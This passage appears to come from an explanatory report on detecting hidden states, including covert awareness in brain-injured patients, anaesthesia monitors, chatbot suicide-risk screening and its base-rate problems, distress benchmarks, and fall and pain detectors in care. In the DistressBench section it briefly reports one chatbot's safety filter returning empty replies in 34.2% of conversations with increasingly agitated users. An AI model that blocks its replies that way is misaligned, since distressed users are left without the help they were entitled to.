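Similar weaknesses had already appeared in a 2011 study by Cruse and colleagues, which reported that EEG could reveal awareness in vegetative patients. Goldfine and others reanalysed the data and found that the result depended on treating repetitions within the same block as independent. Much the same mistake was later found in Goldfine's own test. Kordas (2026), in *Multimodal Assessment of Consciousness with Brain-Computer Interfaces and Artificial Intelligence*, takes the dispute as a warning that a positive EEG result depends on task design, the removal of interference and statistical assumptions.

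A test's published instructions may not be enough to reproduce it. Gorenshtein and colleagues had a second version of du Bois's method written from the same text. It was positive in 96.0% of recordings, compared with 26.5% for the first version. Most of the difference came from whether the computer was allowed to train on recordings from the same block as those it was tested on, which the publication doesn't specify.

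### What false alarms would do to the one in four

Gorenshtein and colleagues say that their results don't prove any earlier patient was a false positive. They rebuilt the analyses themselves, and laboratories that use up-to-date, locally tested procedures may do better. The same caution applies to the study by Bodien and colleagues. Some of its centres compared the strength of brain rhythms, as Goldfine's test does, but their actual false-alarm rate is unknown.

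That rate makes a large difference to how the 25% should be read. The patients who passed are a mixture of those who could do the task and were detected, and those who couldn't but passed by chance:

share who passed = (share able × detection rate) + (share unable × false-alarm rate)

The detection rate among patients who followed commands at the bedside was 38%. If it was the same for the 241 others, the equation gives these estimates:

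| False-alarm rate | Share of the 241 who could do the task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 20% | 27% |

Patients who can't respond at the bedside probably have more severe injuries and may fail the test more often, in which case the true shares would be higher. By these rough estimates, a large number of patients would have hidden abilities even if the false-alarm rate were 10%.

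The false-alarm rate also affects how far a positive result can be trusted for an individual patient. At a rate of 5%, about 8% of the patients who passed would have done so by chance, compared with about 59% at a rate of 20%. A family deciding whether to continue life support needs to know which of these is closer to the truth. Gorenshtein and colleagues recommend reporting every positive result with the false-alarm rate of the exact rule used, including the number of runs allowed.

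### Models trained on bedside diagnoses

Many research groups have tried to avoid giving patients commands. They record the EEG while the patient rests or listens to sounds, and train a model to recognise the EEG patterns of conscious patients. The training requires recordings from patients labelled conscious or unconscious, and these labels usually come from the bedside examinations the model is meant to improve on.

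*Computational predictive processing models of consciousness* (Adama and Bogdan, 2026) reviewed 30 such studies, covering about 2,045 people. Eighteen treated the bedside diagnosis as correct, and only two of these also checked their results against patients' later outcomes. The other 12 tested their models against later outcomes, such as awakening. Twenty-five of the 30 didn't test the model on an independent group of patients, and 16 had fewer than 50 patients.

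The best-tested model, DOC-Forest, had some of the more modest results. It combines 28 features of the EEG and distinguished minimally conscious from vegetative patients with an AUC of 0.75. On patients from other groups in Paris and Liège, its AUC was 0.73 and 0.78. A combination of seven models reached an accuracy of about 93%, but in a study with only 56 patients. A model with so many features to choose from can easily fit the peculiarities of so few people. Both studies took their labels from bedside diagnoses.

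*From scales to circuits* handled doubtful labels differently. It selected patients whose brain data and bedside scores agreed, and treated disagreement as a possible sign of misdiagnosis. It acknowledges that this selection had no follow-up or other independent check. The approach may remove some errors, but covertly conscious patients are by definition those whose brain and behaviour disagree, so a model trained only on consistent patients has no examples of the people it is most needed to find.

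Adama and Bogdan consider later outcomes stronger evidence, but these don't show whether the patient was conscious during the recording. In one study, researchers played sounds to 30 comatose patients on the first and second days after a cardiac arrest, and measured how well the brain's responses distinguished an unusual sound from a repeated one. On the first day, the responses of patients who later died distinguished the sounds at least as well as those of survivors. But every patient whose responses improved by the second day survived. In a later study of about 100 patients, 82% of those who improved woke up. This helps doctors estimate a patient's chances, but a brain can register an unusual sound, and even get better at it, before the person is aware of anything.

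### Monitors during anaesthesia

During operations, hospitals already use monitors that turn an EEG from electrodes on the patient's forehead into a number for consciousness. The best known of these numbers is the bispectral index (BIS), which runs from 0 (no detectable electrical activity in the brain) to 100 (fully awake). Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60.

Early studies reported that BIS monitoring reduced the number of patients who woke during surgery. Two large trials in patients at high risk of waking then compared it with a simpler method, an alarm based on how much anaesthetic gas the patient breathes out.

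| Trial | Definite awareness with BIS | Definite awareness with the gas alarm |
|---|---|---|
| B-Unaware (2008) | 2 of 967 | 2 of 974 |
| BAG-RECALL (2011) | 7 of 2,861 | 2 of 2,852 |

The B-Unaware trial, reported in *Anesthesia awareness and the bispectral index* (2008), found a BIS above 60 in only one of the four patients who had definitely been aware. Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues expected BIS to do better in the larger BAG-RECALL trial, reported in *Prevention of intraoperative awareness in a high-risk surgical population* (2011). Seven patients in the BIS group had definite awareness, compared with two in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial found no evidence that BIS was superior.

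Neither trial shows that BIS is useless, because both compared it with a gas alarm rather than with no alarm. The gas alarm can't help when the anaesthetist gives all the drugs through a vein. Both trials also relied on interviews after the operation, so they would have missed patients in either group who were awake but forgot it, as most of those who respond in isolated-forearm studies do.

A more basic fault is that the BIS can fall in people who are awake. Researchers gave ten fully conscious volunteers muscle-blocking drugs and communicated with them using the isolated forearm technique. The volunteers stayed awake throughout, but their BIS dropped as low as 44, a normal value for surgery.

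Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023), in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, replayed the EEGs from this experiment to a competing monitor. The monitor's main index fell below 60, the level that is supposed to indicate anaesthesia, in 17 of 19 trials. Replaying the same recording gave slightly different results. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025), in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, repeated the exercise with a third device, whose index of consciousness fell below 60 in 15 of the 19 trials.

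The electrodes on the forehead pick up activity from the muscles there as well as from the brain. Awake people tense these muscles and anaesthetised people mostly don't, so muscle activity is a good clue to consciousness as long as the muscles work. All three monitors evidently depend on it. They can therefore perform well in studies of patients who can move, but give a reassuring number for a paralysed patient who is awake and unable to tell anyone.

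## What happens when platforms search millions of users for a rare state?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) puts the first group at roughly 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million users in all.

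When a state is rare, nearly all the users a platform searches are not in it, so even a very accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones.

### A million users

Suppose a platform searches a million users, 1,500 of whom (0.15%) are planning or intending suicide. Its detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, which would be excellent for any test described so far. It detects 1,425 of the 1,500 and misses 75. It also wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 users (1%). Of the 11,410 people flagged, only 12.5% are planning or intending suicide.

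That percentage is the positive predictive value, and the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

The table applies it to both of OpenAI's estimates, with sensitivity fixed at 95%.

| Specificity | False flags per million users | Correct flags, suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) | Correct flags, psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
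|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 50,000 | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| 99% | About 10,000 | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| 99.9% | About 1,000 | 59% | 40% |
| 99.99% | About 100 | 93% | 87% |

Better sensitivity would barely help. If the detector found all 1,500 people at a specificity of 99%, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 12.5% to 13.1%. That share depends almost entirely on how rarely the detector flags the other 998,500 people. With 800 million users, a specificity of 99% would mean about 8 million false flags a week.

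False flags also accumulate, because the platform searches the same people every week. If errors were independent from week to week, a detector with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 5% of unaffected users at least once in a year, and one with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 41%. Real errors are probably less random. A crime novelist might be flagged every week while most people never are, so false flags would affect fewer people, but some of them repeatedly.

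OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

### Where the 0.15% comes from

OpenAI estimates how many ChatGPT users are suicidal by detecting signs in their conversations, not by interviewing a sample of users. It warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and it does not report the method's sensitivity or specificity.

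Misses and false alarms distort any count based on a detector, as they can with the share of patients who pass a command test for covert awareness. Suppose 0.15% is the share of users flagged. If the method never raised a false alarm but detected only half the people with the state, the true figure would be 0.30%. If it had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9%, the true figure would be about 0.05%, and two thirds of the flags would be wrong. The same published number could therefore result from true figures that differ sixfold. The detector in the first example, with 99% specificity, would flag 1.1% of users, so OpenAI must have used a more specific method or corrected its count for false alarms.

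The estimate also describes what people write, which is only partly related to their state. People who hide a suicide plan leave no explicit sign of it, and fiction about a suicidal character may contain many explicit signs of suicidal intent.

### Looking for the people a detector missed

A platform can find its false alarms by reading the conversations it flagged. Misses are much harder to find because they are scattered among all the conversations it didn't flag.

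*Beyond Simulations* (2026) searched 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot for cases in which clinicians confirmed that a user had expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but neither a banner nor the chatbot's reply offered crisis resources. A language model chose most of the conversations the clinicians saw, so they would not have seen cases that the model also missed. To limit this problem, they reviewed 600 more conversations chosen at random.

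The study then applied the "rule of three". If a random sample of *n* cases contains no failures, the true failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 600 conversations, the limit is 0.5%.

That limit is a share of all conversations, including those in which nobody was at risk. On a general chatbot where 0.15% of conversations involved suicidal intent, a random 600 would contain 0.9 such conversations on average and would have a 41% chance of containing none. A detector that missed every case could therefore pass this check. To show that it missed fewer than a tenth of cases, clinicians would have to read about 20,000 random conversations without finding a miss. The check is more informative on a service where more users are at risk.

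### Signs that build up over time

Even a very accurate system would miss some people if it judged messages one at a time, because the evidence is often spread over a long exchange. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested language models on Chinese group chats, showing them each conversation gradually. The models could rule out irrelevant chats after seeing 30% of the text, but they were poor at recognising suicide attempts, the most urgent cases, until they had seen most of the conversation.

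OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might direct a user to a hotline early on but give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe a message was.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced that the company had trained ChatGPT to interpret requests in light of earlier signs of distress and had introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and is supposed to use them only when there is a serious safety concern.

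In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations. Across several conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. The announcement doesn't give the starting levels, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about everyday chats, but it doesn't measure how often the system raises false alarms. A summary based on a misunderstanding could affect several later conversations without the user knowing why.

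OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the other main change. An adult user can nominate a friend or relative as a trusted contact. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief notice without any details of the chat.

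Human review can remove many false alarms. Suppose reviewers confirmed 90% of the 1,425 correct flags in the first example and rejected 90% of the 9,985 false ones. They would send about 2,280 notices, and 56% would be correct, compared with 12.5% of the original flags. But the number of suicidal people missed would rise from 75 to about 218. The real improvement could be smaller, because reviewers read the same words as the detector and may make the same mistakes. OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for either step, and acknowledges that a notice may not always reflect what the person is experiencing.

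Trusted Contact also covers only people who set it up. When a reporter and a colleague tried ChatGPT for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the app never mentioned the feature to the colleague, who was a new user, and its voice assistant at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which could make them reluctant to name anyone.

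### What other companies publish

Anthropic runs a small classifier on conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and shows a banner with helplines when it detects the subject of suicide or self-harm. According to the company's protocol, the banner also appears when a user is writing fiction on the subject or wants to help somebody else, because Anthropic thinks the resources may be useful in those cases too. A flag therefore doesn't mean that the user has been judged suicidal, and many flags that would be false alarms for Trusted Contact are correct by Anthropic's standard. If two companies published the share of users they flagged, they could be counting quite different things.

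In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single test messages involving clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless requests on related topics. In longer test conversations, it responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios. These figures measure Claude's replies, and the company did not report how many users the classifier flags or how often those flags are correct.

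*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compared the public policies of six AI companies as of February 2026. Google's Gemini directed users to crisis resources when it judged a prompt likely to concern self-harm. Meta offered developers a separate model that labels such content and let them decide how to handle it. xAI prohibited the promotion of self-harm, and DeepSeek's terms didn't mention the subject. Most of the companies stated what the chatbot should do, but they were much less consistent in documenting how they detect risk and measure success.

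### Telling distress from ordinary unhappiness

Most people who write about a problem are at most mildly distressed, so a platform's false alarms depend largely on how its models judge these people. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) studied this in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, using 1,198 posts from six Reddit forums that were not mainly about mental health, including ones for veterans, fathers and non-binary people. They recruited 321 people to judge whether each post's author showed no distress, mild distress, or at least moderate distress. Some raters belonged to the group the forum was for and knew where the post came from, and their combined judgement became the reference label. The other raters were outsiders who saw only the text.

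When a community saw no distress or mild distress in a post, open-weight models (those anyone can download) gave the right rating only 31–44% of the time. Most of their errors were overestimates. The table shows the errors across all posts.

| Who judged the posts | Rated distress too high | Rated distress too low |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' combined judgement | 18% | 19% |
| Three families of open-weight models | 23–42% | 4–15% |
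| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 19% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10% | 34% |

The outsiders also lacked the community's perspective but erred about equally in both directions, so a lack of context doesn't explain why the open-weight models overestimated distress. The leading commercial models of 2025 erred in different ways. Claude Opus 4 mostly underestimated distress. GPT-5 overrated many of the milder posts and underrated 39% of the more serious ones, so its errors look balanced overall.

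The researchers deliberately selected emotional posts, and readers saw at least mild distress in 77% of them. This selection may have made the open-weight models look worse than they would in ordinary use. On 240 posts chosen before any filtering for distress, their accuracy for the milder posts was 54%, compared with 44% in the full set, though they still overestimated more often than they underestimated. GPT-5 underestimated slightly more often than it overestimated on these 240 posts, rating 20% of them too low and 14% too high.

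Telling a model which community a post came from, and asking it to adopt that community's view, reduced overestimates but increased underestimates. In a forum for women, the share of posts rated too low rose from 8% to 17%.

The reference labels are readers' opinions, and nobody asked the people who wrote the posts how they had felt. The communities' labels and the outsiders' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.44. In the randomly chosen posts, outsiders thought veterans were asking for support more often than other veterans did (86% against 63%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Fathers, by contrast, saw distress in other fathers' posts more often than outsiders did. A platform that used one standard for everybody would therefore make different errors in different groups.

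### Tests of what the chatbot says next

Several of the best-known figures about chatbots and distress measure the quality of the chatbot's replies. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its October 2025 update, and those who rated ChatGPT's responses agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. They were judging whether a response was desirable, not whether the user was suicidal or psychotic, so the figure doesn't measure how reliably anyone can detect those states from a chat. That level of agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.42–0.54 if the clinicians had called half the responses desirable, but only 0.09–0.28 if they had called 80% desirable.

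The same distinction applies to VERA-MH, an automated safety test that Bentley and colleagues checked against human judgement. Language models played users with various levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five questions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human help. The clinicians' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.77. A language model judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

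The judge's figure is higher partly because the judge was compared with a majority. When Bentley and colleagues treated it as one more rater, agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. But the four models they tried as judges detected only 77–85% of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

The study also contains some evidence about users' states, because each simulated user had an assigned level of risk. The clinicians' ratings matched that level 72% of the time, and 53 of the 59 ratings that didn't match were lower than the assigned level. The clinicians may have missed signs of danger, or the models may have simulated the users unconvincingly. The second explanation is quite likely, because the clinicians found the simulated users' communication only somewhat realistic. Either way, a test with simulated users can't establish how well anyone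 would detect risk in real ones.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. A panel of three language models checked the replies of 25 chatbots against these lists. The best chatbot met 88.4% of the requirements, weighted by importance, and the median one met 71.4%.

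The chatbots were much better at recognising a crisis than at dealing with it. Replies that met every requirement for recognition still omitted at least one recommended resource or safety step 35.3% of the time. But Rein and colleagues read 200 such conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, so most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research with a similar pattern, in which chatbots were good at noticing distress but often failed to refer users to help.

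Recognition also had the lowest agreement among the clinicians (75.1%). They disagreed over whether a reply had to name the distress or could show understanding through its content. A chatbot that detected the distress can therefore lose marks for not naming it, which makes the score an uncertain measure of detection.

One chatbot's safety filter returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A simple test that rewarded refusals would have been misleading, because it would have counted every empty reply as a success.

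For a platform with millions of users, DistressBench's more important limitation is that every conversation in it involves a crisis, so a chatbot that treated everyone as suicidal would never raise a false alarm on it. By the rule of three, a company would need about 3,000 ordinary conversations without a single false alarm to show a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Those conversations should include plenty of difficult ones, such as song lyrics, dark jokes and questions from worried parents.

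### Detecting distress now, predicting suicide later

If a system detects that a person is having suicidal thoughts, someone can check by asking them. Predicting suicide is different because it concerns a future event, and most people who have suicidal thoughts never die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre in the United States, who estimated that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk would kill themselves over the next couple of years.

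In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 365 studies from the previous 50 years that had tried to predict suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. The usual risk factors, such as depression, hopelessness and earlier self-harm, predicted these outcomes only slightly better than chance, with an AUC below 0.6. Prediction had not improved in that time. Most of the studies had tested one factor at a time, so the result did not show whether a computer could do better by combining hundreds of factors.

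Automated systems can at least rank people by suicide risk. In 2018 Gregory Simon and colleagues used the health records of almost three million American patients to predict suicide in the 90 days after a visit. Their models reached an AUC of about 0.85. The 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores preceded nearly half of the suicide deaths that followed such visits.

A test that ranks people well by risk can still be wrong about most of the people it flags when the outcome is rare. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. In a million people, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would flag 112 of the 140 who would die that year, along with about 50,000 others. Only about one flag in 450 would be correct. The proportion is higher among patients already in psychiatric care, but still low. In 2025 Matthew Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies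 of machine learning and found that about 6% of the people classed as high risk later died by suicide. They judged the models too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to treat first.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service in England, reached a similar view in its 2022 guideline on self-harm. It tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment. It also advises against sorting people into low, medium and high risk, and recommends asking what each person needs and how to keep them safe. One reason is that many of the people who die had been placed in the low-risk group, because that group is so large.

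Supporters of prediction reply that a flag can be useful even if it is usually wrong, as long as it leads only to something harmless, such as a phone call. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a model to identify the 0.1% of its patients at highest risk and asks their clinicians to review their care. An evaluation published in 2021 found that these patients attended more appointments and had fewer recorded suicide attempts, but found no difference in deaths. This is a reasonable case for offering extra care based on a score, but it doesn't support withholding care from people with low scores, which is what NICE most wants to prevent.

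A chatbot company is less able than a hospital to predict suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that past attempts are among the best predictors, and most chatbots have no access to a user's medical history. The company also seldom learns what happened afterwards, so it can't easily check its predictions. A prediction that leads to help and prevents a death will look like a false alarm. Noticing that someone is distressed now, and asking about it, avoids most of these difficulties.

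### Images of people who may be unconscious

Platforms that host pictures and videos sometimes also have to judge consciousness. A person lying with closed eyes in a photograph could be asleep, posing, drunk, drugged or dead. A photograph of a sleeping traveller is harmless, but a sexual image of someone who has been drugged is a record of a serious crime. A person who has collapsed on a livestream may need an ambulance.

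A moderator has much less evidence than bedside examiners, who still misjudge many patients. An examiner can give a command, touch the patient and repeat the examination later. A moderator can't do any of this, and a still picture doesn't show whether the person moves. A video may show snoring, a limp arm or a lack of reaction to touch. The caption is weaker evidence, because its writer may be presenting an assault as a game or a staged scene as real.

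The French trial over the rapes of Gisèle Pelicot showed how much people's accounts of such footage can differ. Her husband had drugged her for years and filmed other men raping her. Many of the men said they thought she was pretending to be asleep. The court convicted all 51 defendants in December 2024. It had seen the videos, but it also had toxicology results, messages and Pelicot's testimony, which a moderator would not have.

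Rarity makes automatic detection unreliable here too. Suppose one in every 1,000 images of people with closed eyes showed someone who had been drugged. If a classifier had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, fewer than 9% of the images it flagged would show a drugged person. Human moderators would have to pick out the false alarms. Easy cases such as sleeping babies would inflate the moderators' overall agreement with each other, so a platform should measure agreement on the suspicious images alone.

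Agreement still wouldn't show that they were right, and usually only the person in the picture could say whether the scene was staged. Some services let people report intimate images of themselves. StopNCII, for example, computes a digital fingerprint of the image on the person's device, and participating platforms use it to find copies without judging anyone's state. This works well for people who know that an image exists, but someone who was unconscious when it was taken may never find out.

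## What can care robots and monitors tell about a person's state?

A care robot or bedside monitor can follow one person for weeks, which gives it far more information than a moderator gets from a single picture. But its sensors record only things like movement, sound and heart rate, and software has to infer the person's state from them. The evidence that these inferences are accurate is reasonable for falls, mixed for pain and very thin for confusion and refusal.

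### From stillness to a judgement

If a robot's camera films a woman lying still on the floor of her room, the software has to judge several things correctly before the robot can sensibly call for help.

| Step | What the software concludes | What may really be happening |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the body | Her head, hips and knees are at these points | A blanket hides her legs, and the points are in the wrong place |
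| Classifying the posture | She is lying down | She is kneeling, filmed from above |
| Identifying the event | She fell | She got down to look for a slipper |
| Judging her state | She is unconscious | She is awake and waiting for help |

If each step were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴). The last step is probably right much less often than 95% of the time, because a sleeping person and a collapsed one can look the same on video. SeeMe, which detects tiny facial movements in patients with brain injuries, relies on spoken commands for this reason.

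A camera system may need to locate points on a newborn's face before it can measure a grimace, and this step can fail. *NeoLoc-68* (Bin-Obaid, 2026) describes software that locates 68 of these points. On images from clinical wards, it failed in 5.3% of cases before any fine-tuning, the lowest rate among the models compared. Pain software can't score a face it hasn't found, and if it records these cases as "no pain", it will miss some newborns who are in pain.

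People who watch a good recording can usually agree on whether someone fell, so researchers can check fall-detection software against their judgment. Refusal is harder to identify. A woman who turns her head away when a robot offers her a tablet may be refusing it, but she may also feel sick, not have heard, or not know what the robot is. Even if the software correctly detects a refusal, the gesture doesn't show whether she understood what she was refusing, and clinicians disagree about that even after a full interview.

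According to *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (2025), pressure sensors under a mattress can distinguish lying from sitting and roughly estimate sleep stages. A night nurse could learn from them that a resident has been restless since two o'clock, but would still have to find out whether the resident is in pain, frightened or in need of the toilet.

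### Falls in the laboratory and in a care home

Fall detectors often get nearly perfect results in laboratories. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (2026) describes a wearable device that correctly classified 35 simulated falls and 70 harmless actions, such as sitting, lying down and jumping, by seven participants. By the rule of three, the lack of false alarms in 70 actions shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 4%. People also fall differently on purpose than when they lose their balance. *The evolution of trends and technology in wearable sensors* (2026) reports that sensitivity ranged from 60% to 100% and specificity from 67% to 100% across studies of wearable sensors in people with neurodegenerative diseases.

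Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, tested a camera system on real falls in a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. A camera on the ceiling measured distance with infrared light, so it also worked in the dark. Software located 18 points on the resident's body, tracked how they moved, and sent an alert if the change in posture looked like a fall. Two researchers who didn't know about the alerts or the staff's reports watched all 6,272 hours of recordings and found 74 falls by six residents.

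| | Camera system | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|
| Falls detected, of 74 | 39 (53%) | 21 (28%) |
| Falls detected after a software update, of 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 (29%) |
| Share of alerts or reports that were real falls | 45% | 100% |

The system missed nearly half the falls but still detected almost twice as many as the staff reported. After some of the falls that staff missed, the resident may have got up before anyone arrived. Some of the system's early failures occurred because the software didn't detect the resident in the infrared image or misplaced the body points. The update addressed these problems, but different residents took part before and after it, so it may not explain the whole improvement. The study also excluded people with severe dementia, who may be least able to report a fall.

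The two researchers then judged why each resident had fallen. They agreed on the main cause of 97% of the falls (kappa 0.96), but this is weak evidence about the residents' state of mind because they were judging how the falls looked. They most often chose a problem with attention or planning (43% of falls), which they inferred from behaviour such as a badly judged reach. Kamo and colleagues warn that video can't establish such a problem. The researchers didn't choose loss of consciousness as the main cause of any fall, but nobody was recording blood pressure or brain activity at the time, so they may have missed brief faints.

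Better detection hasn't clearly made residents safer. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (2025) found nine studies that counted falls in hospitals and long-term care, and only one showed a significant benefit, an average of 1.6 fewer falls a month. The evidence did not confirm a reduction in injuries. Counting falls is a fair way to test a mattress alarm that is meant to bring a nurse before the patient stands up. A camera that recognises a fall only after it happens can't prevent it, so it would be better to measure how long people spend on the floor.

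### Pain scores from an app

PainChek, an app that assesses pain in people who can't reliably report it, is already widely used. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* (2026) analysed 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

The app scans the person's face for three seconds and checks for nine movements associated with pain. A staff member then answers 33 yes-or-no questions about things like the person's voice, movement and behaviour. Each sign counts for one point, and a total of 0 to 6 means no pain. A person with six of the nine facial signs and no others would therefore count as free of pain. Most of the possible points come from the staff member's answers, so studies of the total don't show how accurate the facial software is.

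Researchers have mostly compared PainChek with other observer scales. Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021) compared it with the Abbey Pain Scale, on which an observer rates six kinds of pain sign, in 302 paired assessments of 22 aged care residents (*Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*). But the evidence for the Abbey scale is limited, according to *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*.

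*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) reports a study of 63 patients with dementia in two London hospitals. Two raters used the PainChek app on each patient at the same time. At rest, their total scores correlated at 0.71, and they chose the same category (no, mild, moderate or severe pain) for 78% of patients. But because PainChek put most patients in the "no pain" category, chance would have produced about 74% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15. After the patients moved, kappa was 0.42.

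PainChek also found pain much less often than the other scales.

| Scale | Found pain at rest | Found pain after movement |
|---|---|---|
| PainChek | 14% of assessments | 33% of assessments |
| PAINAD | 40% of patients | 51% of patients |
| Abbey Pain Scale | 43% of patients | Not used |

Sampson and colleagues conclude that PainChek is valid and reliable, mainly because its scores correlated with those of the other scales. The correlation with PAINAD was 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement. But a correlation can't show whether the cut-off is in the right place, and a nurse who relied on the app's categories would treat far fewer patients than one who used PAINAD. PAINAD may find too much pain, since it takes only two points out of ten to count as pain. The only way to tell which scale is more accurate is to ask patients who can report their own pain.

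The version for babies, PainChek Infant, uses only the face. It looks for six facial movements and counts two or more as pain. In *The Clinical Suitability of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Pain Assessment Tool*, Hughes, Chivers and Hoti (2023) tested it on videos of 40 infants having vaccinations. Sensitivity and specificity were both about 90%, and the AUC was 0.96.

Hughes and colleagues used the injection as the reference standard, counting the ten seconds after it as pain and an earlier clip, with the baby still in a parent's arms, as no pain. This avoids relying on an observer's opinion, but it makes the task easy. They left out clips of a nurse cleaning the baby's arm and of the baby recovering, when a baby may be upset without being in pain. The test therefore doesn't show how often the app would mistake hunger or fright for pain. All the infants were White and between two and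 seven months old, so the results may not apply to a premature baby in intensive care.

### Cameras, wrinkles and stroke

Other systems use a fixed camera and no questionnaire. The leading one for older people compares each frame with a picture of the same person's neutral face, so it doesn't classify permanent wrinkles as a frown. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* reports an AUC of 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for those without.

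The reference for these figures was an index that trained coders calculate from the face:

pain index = brow lowering + (cheek raising or eyelid tightening, whichever is stronger) + (nose wrinkling or upper-lip raising, whichever is stronger) + eyes closed

The first three terms run from 0 to 5 and the last is 0 or 1, so the maximum is 16. The AUC shows that the software's ratings largely match the coders', but it doesn't show how often either would detect pain in a person whose face stays still.

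Performance also varies between groups of people. Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAIN*, point out that many of the public face datasets used in this research contain mostly young, healthy people, while the average age in long-term care is over 83. Wrinkles change how facial movements look, a stroke can weaken one side of the face, and Parkinson's disease can make the whole face less expressive. A system trained on younger faces could therefore miss pain in the people who most need the system.

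Taati and colleagues tested existing pain detectors on 10,710 generated pictures of artificial people, balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, and found large differences in performance across groups. Adding artificial older faces to the training data improved average precision on real patients by 2.4 percentage points. Using artificial faces makes it easier to test many groups, but the expressions were generated from instructions, such as a lowered brow, rather than caused by pain. The test therefore can't show whether real people from different groups express pain differently.

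As of 2025, researchers were testing the leading camera system in four nursing homes in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. An earlier review, *Pain in dementia* (2019), predicted that such systems would help mainly with bedridden patients in ideal light who show typical signs of pain and no other strong emotion. Few nursing-home residents meet these conditions for most of the day.

### What the robot trials measured

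Care robots have been studied extensively, but little of the research examines whether the robots judge people correctly. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, including older people with dementia and autistic children. The robots included PARO, a soft robotic seal that responds to touch, and small humanoids that talk and gesture. The review pooled results for seven outcomes, such as depression, agitation and quality of life. Only neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly, and that result usually disappeared when the reviewers left out one of the six trials behind it.

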